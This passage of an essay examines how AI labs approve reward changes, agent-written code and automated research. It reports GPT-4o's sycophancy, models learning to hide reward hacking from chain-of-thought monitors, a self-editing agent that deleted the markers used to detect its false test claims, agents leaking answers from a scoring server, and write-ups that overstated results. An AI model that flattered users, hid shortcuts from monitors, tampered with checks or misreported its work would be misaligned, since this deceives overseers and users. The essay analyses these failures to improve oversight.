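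The agents may have done well because people gave them small, clearly specified tasks. Broader studies have mixed findings on code quality. Stolze and Strässle cite an analysis of more than 300,000 AI-written changes in which problems persisted and accumulated. They also cite an experiment with 151 developers in which AI assistance made no significant difference to how easily others could later extend the code.

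Software teams can also automate much of the checking. In Stolze and Strässle's interviews, teams wrote down their requirements and conventions in more detail before an agent started, then used automated checks to reject code that broke them. One person estimated that two thirds of the time now went into refining the specification. Another said that any rule worth having "must be enforced through linting", which means using a program to check code against fixed rules. People then spent less time on individual lines and more on whether the design made sense. Five interviews cannot show that this works better, but automated checks, unlike tired reviewers, are as thorough on the ten-thousandth change as on the first.

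Results can sometimes justify approval better than reading the code would. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. A fall of that size is strong evidence that the fixes worked, whether or not anyone read them all. It is weaker evidence that none of them broke something else, since detecting that would depend on what else the company was measuring.

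Measurements of the agents themselves are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. On its most open-ended coding tasks, the share of sessions that succeeded without corrections reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with another copy of Claude judging success. People would make fewer corrections if the agent had improved, and there is plenty of other evidence that it had, but also if they had stopped checking. Bodkin and colleagues add that an engineer can correct an agent just by noticing a failed result, without understanding the code.

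Stolze and Strässle's interviewees did not think automated checks could replace human judgment. They accepted less understanding of the code when mistakes would have minor consequences. One said developers might not need to understand any line of a short-lived prototype, but would need to understand every statement in a database migration precisely.

Changes to training code also vary in how easily they can be checked and undone. If an agent makes a data-loading script faster, a test can confirm that the new version produces identical output, and a mistake that slips through is usually easy to undo. A change to the reward signal is supposed to alter the model's behaviour, so that test no longer applies. Someone has to decide in advance which changes in behaviour would be unacceptable and measure those. A team can restore the previous version of ordinary software once users complain, but a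 flaw in training becomes part of the model. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such a flaw may go undetected and that removing it means training the model again.

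## Reward changes at OpenAI and Google that passed review

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company had tested the model in several ways before approving the release. It described what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

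Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of the people judging its answers instead of improving the answers.

### Adding users' ratings to the reward

OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. When choosing these signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like the answers, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

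The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and the model's memory of each user. OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately, combines them into one model, and evaluates that model for release.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

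An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.3 higher, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.4 higher. If the ratings get a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer still leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. But if two other changes each move the total by 0.1 towards the flattering answer, that answer leads by 0.04.

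| Changes included | Frank answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Users' ratings only | 0.16 |
| One of the other changes only | 0.20 |
| Users' ratings and one other change | 0.06 |
| All three | −0.04 |

The frank answer scores higher than the flattering one with any one or two of these changes, but lower with all three, so training starts to make flattery more common. A team that tested every change alone and in pairs would have found nothing wrong.

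Adding a reward signal can take as little as one line of code, which adds a weighted score to a total. A reviewer could understand that line completely without learning anything about the other changes or about which answers people like. OpenAI does not say in either post who wrote the code. Its staff tested the model and decided to release it, and their difficulty would have been the same whether a person or an AI had written the code.

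### Good results and an uneasy feeling

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered potential harm by malicious users. None of the tests that the model had to pass measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

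The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. Users seemed to like the new model. But this was weak support for the change, because such a test relies partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups would do well in the test even if its answers had become only more flattering, not better.

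Some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI calls these hand tests "vibe checks" and uses them to catch problems that the measurements miss. Nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the model because the users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

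The users' approval should have counted for little as evidence that the update was sound, because people would probably have liked a flattering model at least as much as a sound one. The testers' unease was vague, but they were more likely to feel it if something was wrong. If, for example, 5% of updates have a serious flaw in behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones, their unease triples the odds of a flaw and raises its probability from 5% to about 14%. If releasing a flawed update does ten times as much harm as a delay, and the delay is long enough to find the flaw, waiting is better whenever the probability of a flaw is above 10%, so under these assumptions the testers' unease would be enough to justify refusing the update.

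OpenAI could not have known the real percentages, because it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, too few to establish how often its testers' impressions predicted trouble. Still, a delay would have given it time to ask the testers what felt off and to write a test for it. A simple test would be to ask the model each question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and count how often the model's answer changed to match.

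The same approval process would probably have stopped a model that failed a safety test or became much worse at mathematics. Approval was therefore meaningful for those flaws but close to a formality for sycophancy.

### Four days in use

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI said this raised safety concerns about users' mental health and emotional reliance on the model.

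Late on Sunday, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The company then changed its approval process. It promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches on the basis of impressions or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests and similar results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteer users.

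These rules give the testers' doubts more influence, as bank regulators wanted for people who challenge financial models. They also put more weight on approving the combined model, where the sycophancy appeared. Whether the rules work depends on what happens the next time testers are uneasy about a model that users like. OpenAI expects its tests to miss some problems that appear only in use.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

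Google's case involved a *chain of thought* (CoT), the text that a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. OpenAI had found that models often state their intentions plainly in this text, sometimes writing "Let's hack", and that a second model can read it and flag misbehaviour. OpenAI presented this monitoring as a way to supervise models whose work people cannot check directly, since nobody can realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

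Such monitoring can catch *reward hacking*, scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

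Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages give the following counts for every 1,000 hacks at the start, assuming the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking.

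| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

By this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. A team that counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model had improved a lot, even though it was cheating more.

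A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 30% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, so an honest attempt is worth 0.3 points on average. A shortcut always earns the point, but the grader deducts 2 points if it detects the shortcut. It detects every shortcut that the model discusses and 20% of the others. A shortcut is therefore worth 1 − 2 = −1 point if the model discusses it and 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 points on average if it doesn't.

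Silent shortcuts score best, so training makes them more common. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever high-scoring attempts have in common, including leaving out words that would reveal a shortcut. Honest work would score best only if the grader caught more than 35% of the silent shortcuts.

If the grader could not read the reasoning, it would catch 20% of shortcuts whether or not the model had discussed them. Both kinds would be worth 0.6, so the model would gain nothing by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning. Consistent with this, words about hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training in a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in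 hacking, since the comparison Cheng quotes covers only the words.

Google found these effects by analysing an existing small run that was not part of any product. In the quotation, Cheng does not say who made the mistake, whether a reviewer had passed it, or how Google noticed it. A person or an AI could have written the faulty code, since Google reports that AI is automating some parts of its research and development while humans remain involved. Anyone who approved the penalty would have believed they were discouraging shortcuts, but the code also discouraged talking about them.

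### The same error at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had made this mistake more than once, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts. It happened with Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, apparently because the company was unsure whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning at all. A technical error later caused it in a very small part of Claude Opus 4.6's training, mostly near the end.

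Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) disclosed a larger error that had gone unnoticed across several models. In about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task), the code that calculated rewards had received the model's reasoning. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, praised OpenAI in the same post for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then found that it had made the mistake too, after checking its past training runs with a system it had built to detect training that grades the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the language models that scored some of the attempts could read the reasoning. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

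Redwood Research suspects that many teams at Anthropic were separately building training tasks, any of which could introduce the error, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. It suggests that someone could have looked at 100 random examples of the exact text the reward code received. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty example is 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the share of faulty episodes.

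| Error | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random examples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, found in 2026 across three models | 8% | Over 99.9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Anthropic, earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

The person checking would also have to know that the reasoning should not be there. They would need to check about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of the rarest error, so a company would need an automated check.

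Redwood describes a check that would work at that scale. A program takes a finished attempt, changes only the reasoning, and scores it again with the reward code. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

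An approver could use this check without understanding the reward code. They would only need to understand what the check compares and why the reasoning should make no difference. The check would work equally well on code written by a person or an AI agent, provided the agent could not tamper with it.

### Knowing the direction but not the amount

The accidental grading of reasoning was partly an ordinary programming error, which a reviewer could have found by tracing through the code which text reached the grader. Reading the code might not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the code for the new reward signal may have done what its writers intended.

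Even a reviewer who noticed that the grader could read the reasoning might not have objected, because giving a grader more information seems sensible, especially if the aim is to catch shortcuts. To recognise the danger, the reviewer would also have had to know that models can learn to hide their intentions when training penalises what they write. OpenAI had published that warning, so someone who knew the research could have foreseen the danger. OpenAI's staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time before the April update.

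In both cases, specialists could have predicted the direction of the effect, but its size was much harder to predict. A little pressure towards agreeable answers may do no harm if another signal outweighs it, and a little pressure on the reasoning may have no noticeable effect among millions of other training examples. The approver needs to know when the pressure becomes strong enough to change the model, and cannot learn that from reading the code.

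Even after OpenAI investigated its own mistake, it was hard to tell what effect the mistake had. The company found that graders' access to the model's reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores. Its measure of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

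Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised about releasing the models. The reviewer still saw a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned not to mention harmful goals or other worrying things in their reasoning.

To show how this could escape detection, the reviewer imagined a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score each time. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 attempts in a million. The average scores would barely change, and the general measure of monitoring might not change either. But the largest companies now do so much reinforcement learning that this fraction could still amount to more training than most published experiments on the subject have used. OpenAI treats the amount of training it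 did as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot do the calculation properly.

Researchers are trying to replace such guesses with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a method for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo says the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. If reviewers could run a reliable calculation before a full training run, they would have much better grounds for refusing a change, though the team would still have to choose which traits to measure.

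A firm rule can sometimes let reviewers reject a change without estimating how much harm it would do. For example, if a company forbids any reward that depends on the model's reasoning, a reviewer can refuse a change as soon as Redwood's check shows such a dependence. Similarly, Dragan and Popa gave Google's experiment as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such rules help only with effects that somebody has already discovered. They can also miss cases, since training on a model's final answers sometimes changes its reasoning as well.

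### Approving a change until the results arrive

When nobody can predict what a reward change will do, a company can approve it provisionally. The first approval would allow only a trial run. Later ones would allow the change in the main training run and then the release of the trained model to users. Before each later approval, people would judge a model already trained with the change, which is easier than predicting a model's behavior from code.

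OpenAI already followed roughly this process in April 2025. It tested adjustments separately, evaluated the combined model, and tried it on a small group before releasing it to everyone. These stages did not catch the sycophancy because none of them measured it, and because the only sign of trouble came from people's impressions, which were not grounds for blocking the launch.

Provisional approval would therefore work better if, before training, the team wrote down which results would make it reject the change. For GPT-4o, the team could have set a limit on how often the model changed its answer to suit the user's opinion. Deciding early also makes it easier to refuse, since nobody has yet spent money on the full training run or promised a release date.

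Google's small trial run revealed the silent shortcuts, but a clean result would not have proved that a much larger run was safe. Testing one change at a time can also miss problems that several changes cause together, as in the invented example of the business plan. The final model therefore needs its own tests, even if each part did well in its trial.

Some changes can also damage the evidence that later approvals depend on. If training teaches a model to stop mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it will do better on a test that relies on that reasoning, even if it still takes them. Google could see the problem because it also checked the solutions for signs of hacking. An approver waiting for test results should therefore ask whether the change could affect the test without improving the behaviour.

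A company can treat its approval as provisional after release only if it can still reverse the change. OpenAI had kept the previous version of GPT-4o, so it was able to switch back in about a day, but this could not undo the advice people had already received. A flaw that takes months to appear is also harder to remove than one users notice over a weekend.

OpenAI had already released the affected models when it discovered that it had been grading their reasoning. Companies also train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could pick up the habit of leaving things out of its reasoning even if its own reward code was correct. Restoring an earlier version of one model would not remove the habit from the others. To keep its approval reversible, a company would have to record which models were trained on which others' outputs and be willing to retrain more than one of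 them.

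## Code, architectures and findings accepted on a score

Some developers now run changes, measure the results and keep whatever scores best, instead of trying to predict what each change will do. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent works this way, and Google uses the resulting programs to train its AI models and design its chips.

### How AlphaEvolve chooses a program

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) a working program, marks the parts it may rewrite, and supplies an *evaluator*, code that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then works in a loop. It takes an earlier program from its database, adds a few others for inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes an edit. The system runs the evaluator on the edited program and stores the program with its scores, so that later edits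 can build on it.

To save computing time, the engineer can set a series of increasingly difficult tests, and a program that does badly on an early one isn't run on the rest. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity, and no person has to approve the individual edits.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one of the resulting programs found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications. This made an important *kernel*, a routine that the chips run repeatedly, 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. Another program helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

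The kernel is an easy case for approval. The new version should give the same products as the old one, apart from rounding, and take less time. An engineer can check both without knowing why the new split is faster.

Scheduling is less clear-cut, because a rule that works well on ordinary days might fail on an unusual mix of jobs. Google DeepMind valued this program's readability, citing "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". An engineer who can read the rule can work out how it would behave in conditions the evaluator didn't cover, and repair it if it goes wrong.

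Readability may matter less where an exact check exists. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers now regularly use it to design the company's next AI chips. Chief scientist Jeff Dean says it proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into those chips. Nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture, so a mistake would be expensive. But engineers can state exactly what an arithmetic circuit must compute. Google required an earlier AlphaEvolve circuit to pass checks that it still computed the same thing. If the newer circuit passed similar checks, Google had no reason to reject it for being counterintuitive.

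Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) quote early users in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines, using rewrites that "no engineer would have tried". At the software company JetBrains, engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". These testimonials come from a sales page, which is unlikely to include failures.

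The customers still had to decide what to measure. The retailer Coolblue wanted better forecasts of demand, so its evaluator combined accuracy over the next seven and 28 days with a strict penalty for underestimating demand. Without that penalty, a program could have scored well while leaving the shop short of stock. Finding a good score can be slow. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that guided it to valid solutions. Approvers need to understand the score they rely on, even if they may not need to understand the program.

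### Four conditions for relying on a score

A score can stand in for understanding when it meets four conditions. The kernel meets all of them fairly well.

| Condition | What can happen otherwise | The faster kernel |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures what matters | The score rises while something unmeasured gets worse | Engineers want correct products sooner, and can measure both |
| The author of the change cannot influence the score | The author improves the score without improving the work | Engineers write the evaluator |
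| Someone checks the result on fresh cases | The change suits only the cases used to select it | Gemini's total training time also fell |
| Failure shows early | People build on the flaw before anyone notices it | Engineers can compare the products with the old kernel's at once |

The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic failed the first condition because OpenAI's trial measured how much users liked the model. The third condition is harder to meet for changes to a model's architecture, because testing them at full size is expensive.

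### Architectures tested on small models

Nobody knows in advance how well a new architecture should work, so researchers train a model with it and measure its performance. People approve human designs this way too, including Shazeer's modified transformer layer, whose success he could not explain. Agents can test far more designs than people can, but only if each test takes little compute, so they start with small models.

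*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, a system that searches for new forms of *linear attention*, a family of designs that process long texts with less computation than the standard transformer. Language models propose a design, write its code, train a model with it and analyse the result. A third of each design's score comes from how well the trained model predicts text, a third from its benchmark results, and a third from a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and efficiency.

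The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The researchers tried about 150 of these designs at 340 million parameters and then five at 1.3 billion. They tested the five on the benchmarks used during the search and on six new ones. The table gives the percentage-point change in average accuracy compared with DeltaNet, calculated from the researchers' results.

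| Architecture | Benchmarks used in the search | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 |
| Mamba2 (human design) | +0.71 | −0.13 |

The design with the largest gain on the familiar benchmarks kept only a sixth of that gain on the new ones. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the best of many candidates, because the winner's score usually reflects luck as well as quality. If a system tests 1,000 changes that do nothing, and each measurement has a random error of about one point, the best change will appear to improve the score by about three points. Most of that apparent gain will disappear in fresh tests.

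Xu and colleagues conclude that their gains did not come from overfitting to the familiar benchmarks. The results support a weaker version of this claim. On the new benchmarks, four of the five designs beat DeltaNet and all five beat Mamba2, but the average gain fell from 0.77 points to 0.29, and differences that small could partly be chance.

The score also gave little weight to speed and memory use. At the largest size, the five designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. The search automatically rejected only designs more than twice as slow as the baseline. It compared designs trained on the same amount of text, but DeltaNet could have processed 21% to 48% more text in the time the new designs needed. A company choosing a design would want to compare them at equal cost.

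Xu and colleagues guarded well against one kind of false success. A language model has to predict each word from the words before it, but a coding error can leak the answer to it. Their system therefore discarded any design whose prediction error was more than 10% below the baseline's, assuming that such a large gain probably came from a leak. At the next stage, it changed later words in a text and checked that the model's internal numbers for earlier words stayed the same. Like Redwood's check on reward code, this test requires an approver to know which changes should make no difference, but not how the design works.

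The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a simpler loop in a project called autoresearch. *AutoResearch Explorer* describes how an agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text. If the result improves, the agent keeps the edit. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model and cut its training time by 11%.

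Here the score can make human review easier by narrowing 700 edits to 20. An engineer could read those in an afternoon and ask why each one helped.

A five-minute test is biased towards changes that make a model learn quickly at the start. For example, larger adjustments at each training step might put a model ahead after five minutes but make it unstable after a week. Karpathy's larger model was a partial check on this, and a company could also test the surviving changes on bigger models and for longer.

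Some effects will not appear at any small scale. If a model is too weak to find a shortcut in its training tasks, testing a change on it cannot show that the change encourages shortcuts. Small models therefore give better evidence about training speed than about how a much more capable model will behave.

### An agent that could edit the evidence

In these searches the agent changed another model, but the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It can change its tools and working methods, but not the language model inside it. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine is tested on programming tasks instead.

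Over 80 rounds of edits, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark. Zhang and colleagues assume an agent that does better on such tasks is also better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a programming task too.

But the agent also sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests. Sakana AI, a company that helped develop the system, reported in 2025 that when researchers asked the agent to fix this, one version removed the markers they used to detect false claims, even though it had been told not to. Its score improved, although it had not solved the problem.

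The agent could do this because the markers were in code it was allowed to edit. It could not edit the process that chose which versions to develop further. Keeping the evidence in that protected part would have prevented this trick, and an approver could require this without understanding any of the agent's edits.

A benchmark can also become less useful without any cheating. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said this benchmark, the version Zhang and colleagues used, had lost its value. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws probably don't explain the agent's rise from 20% to 50%, since the same language model powered it throughout. But a company that kept using the benchmark to approve new models would be relying on a score that became less informative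 each year.

### Nine agents and one number

A research finding is harder to approve than a faster kernel because people will apply it in settings nobody has tested. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment, published in April, in which AI agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

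The agents' score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered. The share is (s − w) / (c − w), where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and s is the strong model's accuracy after training with the new method. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80%, recovering 0.23 of the gap would give 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 would give 79.4%.

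On the task of judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, two researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results, and recovered 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000.

Anthropic then tried the agents' two best methods on other subjects. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Both had beaten the human researchers on the original task, so their original scores did not indicate this difference.

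The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. One of the agents' methods improved the result by 0.5 points, within the random variation. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary. But the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the idea poorly and that it might still work. Even so, a company that had adopted the method because of its score would have seen no measurable improvement.

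The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the agents' computers, so the agents had to send their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. But each question had only two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction, resubmit, and learn the right answer from whether the score rose. Agents did this for the questions they were least sure about.

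Other tricks bypassed the weak teacher. In mathematics, agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right, or ran the code. They also trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that happened to do best, and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

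Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. Someone had to know how the methods worked to recognise them, because a high score from copying the most common answer looks like any other high score. A person who understood the research problem could see that a method that ignores the teacher provides no evidence about how to learn from one.

Fresh questions did not always expose the cheating either. The mathematics and coding shortcuts also worked on harder questions that Wen and colleagues had held out for testing, because those questions had the same quirks as the original ones. Fresh questions can expose a shortcut only if they lack the quirk it relies on, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

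So far, people can follow what the agents propose. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and check the solutions than to invent them. They found some solutions "alien", such as one that chose training examples partly by whether the teacher's labels agreed with the labels of examples the strong model represented similarly. They expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if training rewards only outcomes, and suggest also training agents to make their ideas easier to understand. Anthropic warns that the result could otherwise be an "alien science". Approvers would then find it much harder to spot a new kind of cheating, and would depend on having closed every loophole in advance.

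### Stronger checks, and what they missed

In August, Anthropic reported a larger project with better safeguards. Agents trained models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. A monitoring agent read each proposed method before it ran, and Anthropic excluded methods that damaged the models' general abilities. The best methods still worked when Anthropic tested them on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

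On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average. Methods proposed by six safety researchers closed 20% on average, but the comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas as the agents could.

Anthropic also tried this on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for ways to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its usual training in good behaviour. The best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It needed about 2,000 training examples, few enough for a person to read in several days. Reading them could expose an example that obviously should not be there, but it would not reveal everything the model learned from them.

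A second model checked about 1,600 records of the agents' work for cheating and found attempts in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this check caught most of the cheating, because current models still tend to mention such attempts in their reasoning. There is reason to doubt that this will last, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accidentally graded their models' reasoning.

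These results meet the condition about fresh cases much better than the April ones. They are weaker on early failure, because Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. Some bad behaviour is too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure, and the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody checked. Given these results, an approver could reasonably allow such a method in a trial run, but would need more evidence before using it in a released model.

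### When the write-up is the evidence

An approver may see only the agent's own account of its results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could correct the write-ups because it had a measurement to compare them with, but an approver who read only the write-ups would have overrated both methods.

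Much research has no such measurement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a further computing budget. The agents did all the engineering without help. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

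The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They presented the negative results as real findings, although the tests were *underpowered*, meaning too small to reliably detect the effect. Suppose a method raises a model's success rate from 50% to 60%, and an agent tries 50 tasks with the method and 50 without it. A standard statistical test would detect the improvement only about one time in six. An agent that reported "no significant effect" would describe its experiment accurately but mislead anyone who took the result as evidence that the method didn't work.

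The flaw was in what the agents concluded from their results. Tests and code review would not have caught it, because the code could be correct and the numbers accurate. The original authors could see it because they had spent months on the same questions, which few people approving an agent's research will have done.

The evidence covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, team members say that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and that this could have influenced the work. They recruited collaborators with other views and published their disagreements. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, but newer models may do better. The team also notes that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems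 faster and cheaper, a task where success is easy to measure.

The agents had also submitted their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing as before. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, so a manager who knew nothing about the subject could have refused both papers by following their advice. But these reviewers might reject everything, so the manager would need to know whether they would have accepted the original authors' papers before relying on them.

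## Computer-checked proofs that no one has read in full

Mathematicians have a more dependable automatic reviewer called a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, no matter who or what wrote it. People can then rely on a theorem even if nobody has read the whole proof, so proof checking is the strongest case for approving something without fully understanding it. One of the largest early projects of this kind began because human referees could not finish their review.

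### Referees who were 99% certain

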